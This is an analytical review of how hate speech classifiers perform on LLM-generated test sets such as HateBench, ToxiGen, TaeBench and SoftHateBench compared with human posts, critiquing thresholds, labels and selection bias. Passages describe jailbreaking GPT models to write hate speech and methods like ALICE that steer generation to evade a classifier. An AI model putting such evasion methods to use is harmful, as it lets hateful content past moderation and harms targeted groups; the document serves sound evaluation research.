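The table shows recall and F1 on the generated texts, F1 on the human posts, and the gap between the two F1 scores. The last four classifiers are open models trained specifically on hate speech. F1 is macro-averaged, meaning it is the mean of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes.

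| Classifier | Recall, generated | F1, generated | F1, human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.679 | −0.142 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.632 | −0.220 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.595 | −0.187 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.543 | −0.187 |
| LFTW | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.660 | −0.165 |
| TweetHate | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.742 | −0.122 |
| HSBERT | 0.895 | 0.785 | 0.548 | −0.237 |
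| BERT-HateXplain | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.558 | −0.197 |

### Why the human posts are hard

The human posts come from the Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) dataset of 39,565 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used automatic scores to pick comments for labelling instead of sampling at random. They took extra comments that looked hateful. They also took extra comments that mentioned an identity group but looked friendly, in the hope of finding replies to hate speech and expressions of support. One such reply argues that the chance of being shot by a Muslim in America is almost nil. A classifier can easily mistake that for hate, and HateBench has few harmless texts that argue with anyone.

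MHS also has many borderline cases. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, and a statistical model combined the answers into a continuous score. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, a score above 0.5 is roughly hate speech and a score between −1 and 0.5 is neutral or ambiguous. To calculate F1, a researcher has to choose a cutoff score, and comments just above and below it get opposite labels despite being almost equally hateful. HateBench probably has fewer borderline cases because its prompts ask for praise or abuse.

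The share of hateful texts also differs. It is 46% in HateBench and 26% in MHS as labelled in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024). *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) labels MHS tweets by a different rule and counts 33% of them as hateful. Perspective flagged 87% of HateBench's hateful texts and about 22% of its harmless ones. If those two rates stayed the same and the hateful share fell to between 26% and 33%, Perspective's F1 would fall from 0.82 to between 0.77 and 0.80. It scored 0.68 on the human posts, so the difference in hateful share explains at most about a third of the gap.

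Perspective was also at a disadvantage because Shen and colleagues used its score for identity attacks. That score's definition matches their definition of hate speech, but when Kennedy and colleagues compared Jigsaw's scores with their own human ratings, the correlation was only 0.42 for identity attacks, against 0.66 for general toxicity.

TweetHate, by contrast, had an advantage because Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained it on data that included about 6,000 tweets from MHS. Its score on human posts, the highest of the eight, therefore comes partly from texts it had already seen, and its true gap may be wider than 0.12.

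Some classifiers score higher on other human datasets than on HateBench. OpenAI's model reached an F1 of 0.999 on HateCheck, a set of test sentences written by experts, higher than any classifier's score on HateBench. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four classifiers on HateBench and three human datasets. Llama Guard 3 scored 85.3% on HateBench and 55.5% on MHS. But LFTW scored 82.3% on Davidson, an older set of human tweets, and 79.4% on HateBench, while a Twitter model from Cardiff scored 90.8% on Davidson and 82.7% on HateBench. HateBench is therefore easier than MHS, but not easier than human writing in general.

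### GPT-4 and the false alarms

Scores on GPT-4's texts were much lower. Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.621 on GPT-4's, which is below its score on human posts. Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers probably cannot identify hate speech from newer models with larger vocabularies, but their figures contradict this, at least for Perspective.

Perspective's reported accuracy on harmless texts was 0.815 for those from GPT-3.5 and 0.463 for those from GPT-4. Recall for each generator was not reported, but it can be calculated from the published F1, the counts of hateful and harmless texts, and the number of false alarms.

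| Perspective's results | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 1,079 | 321 |
| Harmless texts | 422 | 726 |
| False alarms | 78 (18%) | 390 (54%) |
| Hateful texts caught (calculated) | about 94% | about 98% |
| Macro F1 | 0.878 | 0.621 |

Perspective caught slightly more of GPT-4's hate speech than of GPT-3.5's. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran Perspective on the same texts in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, and their results support the calculation. Their F1 scores, which appear to cover only the hateful class, are 0.933 for GPT-3.5 and 0.613 for GPT-4, almost exactly what the counts in the table imply.

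GPT-4's texts also include a smaller share of hate speech, which by itself lowers F1 slightly. If Perspective had the same error rates on GPT-4's texts as on GPT-3.5's, its F1 would have been about 0.84. The rest of the drop, to 0.62, comes from the extra false alarms.

Swearing probably causes most of the false alarms. According to Shen and colleagues, 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contain profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. These shares nearly match the false alarm rates of 54% and 18%, although the paper does not show that the texts with profanity are the ones wrongly flagged. Becker and colleagues quote one harmless text, full of obscenities, that expresses admiration for how Native Americans adapted to harsh environments.

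The swearing comes from the jailbreaks, and the two models seem to have responded to them differently. Only 918 of the 1,836 prompts for each generator asked for something negative, yet GPT-3.5 wrote 1,079 hateful texts, so it must have answered at least 161 neutral or friendly requests with hate. GPT-4 refused more than twice as often and wrote far less hate. For the friendly requests, it apparently adopted the chatbot's foul language but not its hatred. A jailbreak that didn't tell the models to swear might have removed most of the drop.

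Shen and colleagues offer a second explanation, that GPT-4's texts are less readable, less natural and more varied in vocabulary, which makes them harder to classify. Perspective's recall did not fall, so this explanation isn't needed for its result. The size of the drop also varies by classifier. OpenAI's model fell from 0.905 to 0.658, but TweetHate fell only from 0.840 to 0.824.

### The generator's identity and age

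HateBench compares two versions of the same model only once, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other generators don't fit a pattern in which newer models are harder to classify. Vicuna is newer than GPT-3.5, since its makers fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, but all eight classifiers scored higher on Vicuna's texts than on GPT-3.5's. OPT, from May 2022, is the oldest of the six generators, and its texts were among the hardest to classify. TweetHate's F1 was 0.949 on Vicuna's texts and 0.731 on OPT's, a larger gap than the one between its scores on all generated texts and on human posts.

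Part of the difficulty with OPT is that annotators agreed less on how to label its texts. Their agreement was 0.61 for OPT's texts and 0.96 for GPT-4's. PersonaHate (Zhang and colleagues) describes OPT's output as full of fragments, leftover prompt text and incomplete sentences. When people can't agree whether a text is hateful, a mismatch between a classifier's output and the label is little evidence that the classifier is wrong.

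*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared human texts with texts from several OpenAI models and found that the vocabulary patterns of the newer models, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, were further from human writing than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Text from newer models may therefore be a poorer substitute for human posts, but this doesn't mean that hate speech from these models would be harder to detect.

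### A replication in which newer models refused

Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench procedure with the six original generators plus Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano, and added OpenAI's omni-moderation to the classifiers. F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 on the original HateBench texts and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the human posts in MHS. Every classifier scored on both again did worse on MHS, by 0.18 to 0.34.

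These gaps look wider than the original ones partly because F1 for the hateful class is more sensitive to prevalence than the macro average is. If Perspective's error rates stayed the same and the hateful share fell to between 26% and 33%, its F1 for the hateful class would drop from 0.82 to between 0.69 and 0.75. Its actual score on MHS was 0.48, so the change in prevalence leaves much of the gap unexplained.

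The attempt to generate new hate speech had mixed success. Each model received 1,836 prompts.

| Generator | Hateful texts, 2025 | Hateful texts, replication | Refusals, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |
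| GPT-OSS | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |

GPT-4, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano produced no hate speech. GPT-3.5 produced less than half as much as before because only one of the two jailbreaks still worked on it. All the hateful texts in the new set therefore come from GPT-3.5 and five small open models, four of which were in the original study.

Becker and colleagues nevertheless write that classifiers still perform much worse on texts from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. They have no evidence of this for GPT-5-nano, because it produced no hateful texts. Without hateful texts, recall can't be measured, and F1 for the hateful class is zero if the classifier flags anything and undefined if it flags nothing. For such models, the study could measure only how often classifiers flag harmless texts.

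The refusals are a useful but narrow finding. They show that two publicly known jailbreaks no longer work on three OpenAI models, the newest from August 2025. Other prompts may still work on other models. PersonaHate asked eight models for a fictional character's private views of a group and reports that personas made refusals less common. Someone who wants hate speech can also use Mistral 7B, which refused 6 of 1,836 requests. Neither HateBench study can show whether classifiers would catch hate speech from the most capable current models.

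The labels on the new texts are less reliable than the original ones. Becker and colleagues could not label 16,524 answers by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini. On the original HateBench texts, its labels matched the human ones 86.4% of the time. Most of its errors were texts it labeled hateful but people had not (748, against 270 hateful texts it labeled harmless). In a check of 900 new answers, agreement was 87.6%, with errors in the same direction.

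The judge is about as accurate as the classifiers under test. TweetHate's accuracy against the human labels in the original study was 86.6%. A classifier that agreed with people on every text would disagree with the judge on roughly one in seven, so small differences between classifiers on the new set don't show which is more accurate.

The judge's labels may also favour omni-moderation, as Becker and colleagues suspect, because the two models share a maker. Omni-moderation's F1 rose from 0.84 on the original texts with human labels to 0.89 on the new texts with the judge's labels, while TweetHate's fell from 0.84 to 0.82.

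The team used the same version of OPT and the same prompts as the original study, but the number of texts labelled hateful rose from 310 to 742. Much of this increase may be mislabelling, because in the manual check the judge disagreed with people on 36% of OPT's texts, mostly by calling harmless ones hateful.

### Thresholds fitted to the test data

Shen and colleagues' paper gives no thresholds, but Becker and colleagues inferred values of 0.356 for Perspective and 0.055 for OpenAI's older model from the original data files. Such unusual values suggest that Shen and colleagues also fitted their thresholds to data.

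For the replication, Becker and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for each classifier and kept the one with the highest F1. They don't say which texts they used for this, and they don't mention holding any back for the final test. But they describe their results for both generated sets as "F1-optimized", so they very probably tuned the thresholds on the same generated texts they tested on. That raises the scores on generated text. It also makes the comparison with human posts unfair if the classifiers judged those posts at thresholds chosen for something else.

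The scores on MHS suggest that the thresholds used for Perspective and BERT-HateXplain were not the best ones for that dataset. A threshold of zero flags every text, which gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of texts that are hateful. The best threshold must score at least as high. If 33% of MHS posts are hateful, as among the tweets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados labelled, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.49. In the replication, Perspective scored 0.48 on MHS and BERT-HateXplain 0.47, so neither threshold can have been the best one unless Becker and colleagues used a labelling with fewer hateful posts.

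Another result suggests the same thing. The team found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The team attributed this to its own thresholds, because the problem disappeared with the original ones. The 595 flagged texts were probably MHS posts, since neither generated set contains that many texts about gay people (the new one has 314).

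It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from tuning. On generated text, the F1 of TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds, so tuning can't have raised it by much. Their F1 was still 0.18 to 0.27 lower on the human posts. But F1 may have stayed flat because most of the generated texts seem to get scores close to 0 or 1. If more of the human posts get scores in the middle, a threshold tuned on those posts could raise F1 a lot. A fair comparison would set one threshold on separate data that includes both kinds of text, or tune on part of each dataset and test on the rest.

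### Why simple requests produce easy texts

A request to say something toxic about refugees specifies both the target and the attitude. The generator can satisfy it by naming the group and adding an insult, and often does only that. One of Dolly2's hateful texts is a group's name followed by "people are stupid". Human hate speech often leaves the group unnamed or relies on an earlier post or a shared joke, but these prompts don't call for that.

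Names and insults also strongly affect the classifiers' scores. Shen and colleagues took 1,000 of their texts, replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the score changed. For Perspective, the most influential words included "gay", "inferior", "burden" and "weak", and the lists for OpenAI's model and TweetHate were similar. A text that combines such words is easy to detect. The jailbreaks add swearwords, which make hateful texts even easier to detect but also cause false alarms on harmless ones.

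The prompts also limit variety. With six requests and two jailbreaks, many answers for a given group differ only slightly. In PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues criticize direct prompting for this and call GPT-4's HateBench texts "often formulaic". *&lt;think&gt; So let's replace this phrase with insult... &lt;/think&gt;* (2025) found that generated insults tend to have a narrow vocabulary in any case. With this repetition, a few patterns can determine the overall score, and classifiers handle most of those in HateBench well.

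Generated tests can be too easy in other fields as well. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, two reading tests for language models. CondaQA questions are about the implications of negated statements, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic. The team kept revising its prompts until 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions followed the original guidelines, and it used only valid questions for the comparison. Researchers who saw human-written and generated questions side by side often preferred the generated ones.

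The generated tests were easier than the human originals. Five language models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions, and all five were more accurate on the generated CondaQA questions, by 0.4 to 14 points. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B's score on a stricter CondaQA measure, which fell from 51% to 36%. This measure counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions of a passage.

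Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions follow regular patterns or are less inventive than human ones. They also suspect that the step-by-step prompts that made the questions valid may have made them simple. HateBench's texts could be easy to classify for similar reasons, since clearly hateful text isn't necessarily hard to recognize.

The DROP comparison is flawed because the people who wrote the original questions had to keep going until an older model failed to answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Some of the 17 to 24 points may therefore reflect this filter rather than who wrote the questions. Researchers often choose human test items because they are difficult, as Kennedy and colleagues did when they sought out replies to hate speech. A generated set made without that step will tend to look easier.

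An easy test would still be useful if it ranked models correctly. The generated CondaQA questions did not, since GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the five models on them but the lowest on the human questions. Rankings were more consistent in HateBench, where the same four classifiers lead on generated texts and on MHS, with TweetHate first and the unbiased Detoxify last on both.

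## Text generated to be implicit or to mislead a classifier

HateBench's simple prompts produced text that was easy to classify, but other generated test sets are meant to be difficult. Their makers have a model write toxic text without slurs or swearwords, or use a classifier's scores to find texts it gets wrong. Classifiers often do badly on these sets, partly because the classifiers are weak, but also because many of the texts labelled toxic are harmless and some texts were included only because a classifier failed on them.

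### ToxiGen and prompting by example

Large generated test sets began with *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), for which GPT-3 wrote 274,186 statements about 13 groups, including Muslims, women, Native Americans and people with physical disabilities. By a word-list count, 98.2% of the statements contain no slurs or swearwords, compared with only 30% of the texts in Davidson, an older set of tweets written by people.

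The researchers prompted GPT-3 with examples rather than asking it for hate speech. Each prompt was a list of five sentences about one group, followed by an empty sixth item, which GPT-3 filled with a similar sentence. The sentences in the toxic prompts came from hate forums and Reddit, and those in the benign prompts came from news articles and blogs. The researchers added GPT-3's best outputs to their pool of examples and drew five at random to generate each new statement.

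Half of ToxiGen's statements were generated from toxic prompts and half from benign ones. In human datasets, some groups appear almost only in hateful posts. In one dataset, more than 93% of the texts that mention Jewish people are toxic, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat any mention of them as a sign of toxicity. ToxiGen's harmless statements about the same groups can be used to test whether a classifier makes this mistake.

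For about 5% of the statements (14,174), the team used a method called ALICE, which brings a classifier into the writing. A language model writes one word at a time and normally chooses among the words it finds probable. ALICE scores each candidate word by

λ_L × log p_LM + λ_C × log p_CLF

where p_LM is the language model's probability for the word, given the text so far, and p_CLF is the classifier's probability that the text including the new word belongs to a chosen class. The weights λ_L and λ_C were both 0.5. After a toxic prompt the chosen class was "benign", so ALICE looked for toxic statements that the classifier would miss. After a benign prompt it was "toxic", to produce harmless statements that set off false alarms. The language model's term keeps the sentence fluent. The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on text from banned Reddit communities and then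 on labelled offensive posts.

Some texts generated from toxic prompts got low scores from HateBERT because it didn't detect their toxicity, and others because they were harmless. When the team gave the same 62 toxic prompts to GPT-3 with and without ALICE, annotators judged 40% of the texts generated with ALICE to be toxic, compared with 68% of those generated without it. Steering a generator toward text that a classifier scores as non-toxic also tends to make the text less toxic.

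### How many of the toxic texts are toxic

ToxiGen's labels come from the prompts, so a statement counts as toxic if the five examples before it were toxic. To check this, Hartvigsen and colleagues had annotators rate a test set of 792 statements and a larger random sample of 8,960. Most annotators took 90.5% of the 792 for human writing. The ratings of harm are less reassuring, as the larger sample shows:

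| | Ordinary generation | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from toxic prompts judged toxic | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Texts from benign prompts judged non-toxic | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Toxic texts that HateBERT missed | 26.9% | 59.0% |
| Non-toxic texts that HateBERT flagged | 11.4% | 15.5% |

(In this sample ALICE's texts were toxic more often than the ordinary ones, unlike in the test with 62 prompts. The two methods did not share prompts here, which may be why.)

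About four in ten of the ordinary texts labelled toxic are not clearly toxic. A classifier that agreed with the annotators on every text would have a recall of only 58% and an accuracy of 74% against the prompt labels. Those errors would come from GPT-3's failure to follow the examples, not from the classifier. The dataset is also less balanced than the prompt labels suggest, since the annotators judged at most about a third of it to be toxic.

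Of the texts that annotators had already judged toxic, they also considered 94.5% to be hate speech. The paper's abstract gives this figure, which is easy to mistake for label accuracy.

*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which combines ToxiGen with four other datasets, calls ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" and relabels its texts. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, kept the original labels but used only texts for which a classifier agreed with them. Its 20,000 hateful texts came from toxic prompts and scored at least 0.8 on a RoBERTa classifier that Hartvigsen's team had trained on the human ratings.

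That probably removes most of the wrong labels, but it also excludes toxic texts that were hard for the RoBERTa classifier. The same texts may well be hard for other classifiers, so recall on the remaining texts is likely to be too high.

### Scores on ToxiGen, before and after training on it

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) tested all eight toxicity models that had more than 3,000 downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, at the start of 2024. Seven of them were between 56% and 67% accurate on ToxiGen. These are small fine-tuned models, several of them versions of Detoxify, so the results are weak evidence about current guard models. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the texts were toxic. If 30% were toxic, as among the 792 texts, a program that flagged nothing would be 70% accurate.

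The same seven models did no better on two difficult human-written sets. They scored 53% to 57% on DynaHate, whose writers were trying to fool a model, and 56% to 69% on Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts with much implicit bias. So the gap between public and generated text nearly disappears when the public set is also hard. This fits the idea that the usual public sets cover implicit toxicity poorly.

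The eighth model, ToxDectRoBERTa fine-tuned on ToxiGen, scored 83% on ToxiGen but 58% on DynaHate and 64% on Social Bias Frames, where one of the other seven beat it. *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) reports 78% on ToxiGen for what appears to be the same model, so scores can differ even when the model and dataset are the same.

Hartvigsen's team had reported larger benefits from this kind of training. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

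| Human-written test set | HateBERT | After fine-tuning | ToxDectRoBERTa | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The 7 to 19% gain the paper reports is HateBERT's improvement in points of AUC, while ToxDectRoBERTa gained 5 to 9 points. Since the training labels were noisy, any improvement on human text is evidence that GPT-3's implicit toxicity resembles human implicit toxicity in some way. But on human text HateBERT started near chance and was still a weak classifier after training, whereas on ToxiGen's own validated texts its AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96.

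Small differences between classifiers on ToxiGen deserve little attention. Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned ToxDectRoBERTa on ToxiGen 40 times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and kept the 35 models that were about as accurate as the original. These models gave conflicting labels to 28.6% of the test texts. That share grows as more models are compared, and any two models disagreed on only 6.8% of the texts on average, but whether a classifier flags a given harmful text may still depend on chance.

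### Texts selected because a classifier fails

Suppose a classifier catches 9,500 of 10,000 harmful texts, and a researcher builds a test set from the 500 it missed. The classifier's recall on this set is 0% by construction. A much worse classifier that caught only 5,000 would also score 0% on a set built from its own misses. The researcher can use such a set to learn what kinds of text the classifier misses, but not how often it misses them in use. That depends on how common those kinds of text are, which can't be determined from a set containing only misses.

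ALICE is a milder case, since it only steers the text towards HateBERT's mistakes, and HateBERT still caught 41% of the toxic results. But the increase in missed toxic text, from 27% to 59%, depends largely on how much weight the team gave the classifier's term. With a greater weight, HateBERT would probably have missed more.

Testing another classifier on the same texts helps, because nobody chose the texts for its failures. If it does well, the weakness belongs mostly to the first classifier. If it also does badly, the two probably share a blind spot. Hartvigsen's team made this comparison on the 792 validated texts, using both classifiers as they were before fine-tuning:

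| AUC | Ordinary texts | ALICE texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (used to steer ALICE) | 0.72 | 0.44 | −0.28 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |

HateBERT did worse than guessing on the ALICE texts, as expected, because ALICE searches for HateBERT's mistakes in both directions. ToxDectRoBERTa's performance fell only about a fifth as much, so most of the added difficulty was specific to HateBERT. Testing HateBERT alone could easily have led to the conclusion that classifiers in general fail on implicit toxicity.

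ToxDectRoBERTa's score of 0.59 comes from texts collected based on another classifier's errors, so it doesn't estimate how ToxDectRoBERTa would do on ordinary implicit toxicity. It would also be unfair to rank the two classifiers by their scores on these texts.

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon showed such transfer on a larger scale in *TaeBench* (2024). They ran 25 automatic methods that alter toxic comments and tweets until a classifier labels them benign. They used three classifiers of their own as targets, then tested four others on the altered texts. They also altered harmless texts until the target classifiers flagged them. The table shows the error rates of the four other classifiers.

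| Classifier | Toxic comments missed | Toxic tweets missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 8.9% | 7.3% | 60.3% |
| OpenAI moderation (older text model) | 21.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% |
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 36.1% | 81.3% |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 77.2% | 67.4% | 3.5% |

The three target classifiers missed all of the toxic texts by construction. The others missed between 7% and 77%, so the texts fooled some classifiers far more often than others. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, missed the fewest toxic texts but also flagged 60% of the harmless comments. Llama Guard flagged almost none of the harmless comments but missed most of the toxic texts, which suggests that the two systems differ largely in how readily they flag anything.

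Llama Guard's 77% does not show that the alterations misled it, because it may have missed many of the original comments too. Those comments come from Wikipedia discussions and are often crude, and a Llama Guard model missed most profanity in Harsh and colleagues' tests. A test of this kind should report recall on both the original and the altered text, since the difference is the effect of the alteration.

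### Quality filters and label validity

An altered toxic comment may no longer be toxic. In one of TaeBench's rejected examples, an insult about a city's leaders had turned into praise. A classifier that labels this text benign is correct, but an automatic count would still treat it as fooled. Zhu and colleagues therefore put their 936,742 altered texts through a series of filters and had people rate 200 texts from each stage.

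| After this step | Texts left | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28% of the texts passed the filter. About two-thirds of the rejected texts were exact duplicates, so a rejected text did not necessarily have a bad label. The raters found 88.5% of the unfiltered texts toxic, a much higher rate than for the texts from ToxiGen's toxic prompts. This is unsurprising, since the altered texts began as comments that people had labelled toxic.

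The toxicity filter kept a text only if Mistral 7B and a fine-tuned ToxiGen classifier both labeled it toxic. It removed 137,110 texts. If the raters' samples are representative, about 104,000 of these were toxic and 33,000 were non-toxic, which reduced the number of non-toxic texts from about 48,000 to 15,000. These estimates are rough because each sample had only 200 texts, but most of the removed texts were very probably toxic.

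This step may make TaeBench easier, because it discards toxic texts that at least one of the two models failed to recognize, and many of those may have been the hardest. The remaining texts are ones that three other classifiers missed but both of these models recognized. The Twitch audit's filter has the same bias. Human labeling would avoid this bias, but it is expensive for hundreds of thousands of texts. A sensible compromise is to have people label random samples of both the texts the filter rejects and those it keeps.

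### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short cases that all test one ability, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a denial of hate. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 of these tests, with 3,728 cases in total. The team drew the abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Most of the cases come from templates filled in with the name of one of seven groups. Five annotators read each case, and the team dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

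Eighteen of the tests contain hate and eleven contain harmless text that resembles it. In December 2020 Perspective correctly classified 90% of the hateful cases but only 48% of the harmless ones, a weakness that testing on the hateful cases alone would have missed. It wrongly flagged 96% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and more than 80% of those that quote or mention hate to condemn it.

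Each test has a narrow subject, so a failure shows a developer what to fix. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that a particular weakness is absent. The cases average nine words, and a classifier that handles all of them may still fail on longer or less direct text. Some systems now have little room left to improve on the set. OpenAI's moderation model was almost perfect on it in the HateBench study, and three general-purpose models from 2025 get 93% to 95% of the cases right. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten other languages, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25.

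In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) replaced the templates with text generated by GPT-3.5. They prompted it for messages that fit each ability and group, covering 24 of the 29 abilities and leaving out those about unusual spelling. A second model then checked whether each message had the intended properties, and 4,731 of 5,874 passed. Of the messages that people checked, 93% had the right label, and an expert found that 89% tested the intended ability.

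The remaining errors can be serious. One example in the paper calls for eradicating heterosexuals but is labeled "non-hateful" because GPT-3.5 wrote it as abuse of an unprotected group. Sexual orientation is protected under HateCheck's own definition, so a classifier that correctly flags this message is scored as wrong.

HateBERT was less accurate on the generated messages than on the templates in 10 of the 13 hateful tests, by as much as 30 percentage points. Jin and colleagues present this as a weakness that HateCheck had hidden. But in 7 of the 11 harmless tests HateBERT was more accurate on the generated messages. Its average predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, explain both results:

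| HateBERT's average prediction | HateCheck | GPT-HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful cases | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Harmless cases | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Difference | 0.278 | 0.409 |

HateBERT gave lower scores to both hateful and harmless messages in the generated set, probably because the wording is milder. The gap between the two groups' scores grew, so on average it distinguished them better in the generated text, although its recall fell. Generating only hateful messages would have shown the drop in recall but not the wider gap.

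The team also tested the version of HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen, expecting it to cope better with implicit hate. Its macro F1 on GPT-HateCheck was 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the original, because it classified most messages as harmless. This result may be compatible with the gains that Hartvigsen's team reported, which were in AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have a high AUC and still have a low F1 if it scores most hateful texts below the 0.5 threshold. The paper gives no AUC, so it is unclear whether the model would have performed well with a different threshold.

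SynthEval is designed to discover which tests to write. For toxicity, the researchers had Llama 2 write 100,000 sentences, each starting from five words taken from ToxiGen. They labeled these sentences using two small classifiers trained on ToxiGen, and again using Llama 2. They then read the 10,000 sentences on which a classifier and Llama 2 disagreed most, and turned eight of the patterns they found into templates with known answers.

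The larger classifier, based on RoBERTa, was right on only 9% of harmless negative opinions such as "This book is awful". When a statement that a nationality deserves to die was followed by a denial such as "That's wrong!", RoBERTa correctly passed 11% of the examples, while the smaller DistilBERT passed 88%. This test has to be read together with a matching one that leaves out the denial, where DistilBERT caught only 13% of the statements. DistilBERT let most of the statements through either way, so its 88% doesn't show that it recognized the denials.

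The 9% measures the error rate on that template, since the researchers filled it with many different words and scored every sentence. It isn't an estimate of how often RoBERTa is wrong on ordinary text, because they wrote the template after seeing RoBERTa fail. Zhao and colleagues' search also misses toxic sentences that both Llama 2 and the classifier label harmless, because people read only the sentences on which the two disagree.

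### Hostile arguments within platform rules

Some hostile text breaks none of a platform's rules. A writer can appeal to public safety or tradition, mention a fact about a group and leave the reader to conclude that the group should be kept out. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, call this soft hate speech. To build a test set of it, they took 4,745 hateful posts from public datasets and had DeepSeek-V3.1 turn the hostile view in each into a calm argument. Each argument also has two vaguer versions, one that hints at the group instead of naming it and one that hides the hostility behind disclaimers.

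Twelve models, from small classifiers to GPT-5-mini, flagged 76.8% of the original posts on average and far fewer of the arguments. But the annotators who checked 500 examples of each version did not find a hostile view in all of them. The last column is calculated as if every flagged text were valid, so it gives the highest recall the models could have had on valid texts.

| Version | Flagged | Valid according to annotators | Highest possible recall on valid texts |
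|---|---|---|---|
| Calm argument | 43.5% | 85% | 51% |
| Group only hinted at | 32.9% | 76% | 43% |
| Hostility disguised | 21.2% | 64% | 33% |

Wrong labels can therefore explain at most about a quarter of each drop. How the team selected the texts may explain more. It kept an original post only if at least eight of eleven detectors flagged it, and about half of the twelve tested models were among those detectors. It kept a calm argument only if it passed a filter of two other hate speech classifiers. The first rule raises the scores on the originals and the second probably lowers those on the arguments, so the gap is wider than it would be between random samples of each.

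GPT-5-mini is a fairer case because it was not used in either selection. It flagged 92% of the originals, 70% of the calm arguments and about half of the posts in each vaguer version. The drop is still large, but the originals were posts that were easy for other detectors to flag.

Whether a missed argument is an error depends on the classifier's task. One original post is about setting fire to a woman's headscarf. The calm version states that public institutions often ban clothing seen as promoting a religious ideology, and that several secular states have rejected headscarves. Someone could write those sentences to stir up hostility, but they could also appear in a news report. A classifier that enforces rules against slurs and threats is correct to let them through. The general-purpose models had an advantage because their instructions listed calls for exclusion or the removal of rights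 as hateful, while the guard models used their own policies. On the calm arguments, the four open general-purpose models averaged 65% and the three guard models 35%, and part of that difference may come from the instructions.

The main results don't include a false positive rate, so some are hard to interpret. Qwen3Guard flagged 28% of the calm arguments but 71% of those that only hint at the group. It may be detecting coded language, as Su and colleagues suggest, or it may flag any vague reference to "those people". In a separate test with harmless arguments built in the same way, GPT-5-mini classified 73% of the texts correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 62%. Both scored 95% on HateCheck. People agreed with the intended labels on 86% of a similar sample, so the highest realistic score is well below 100%.

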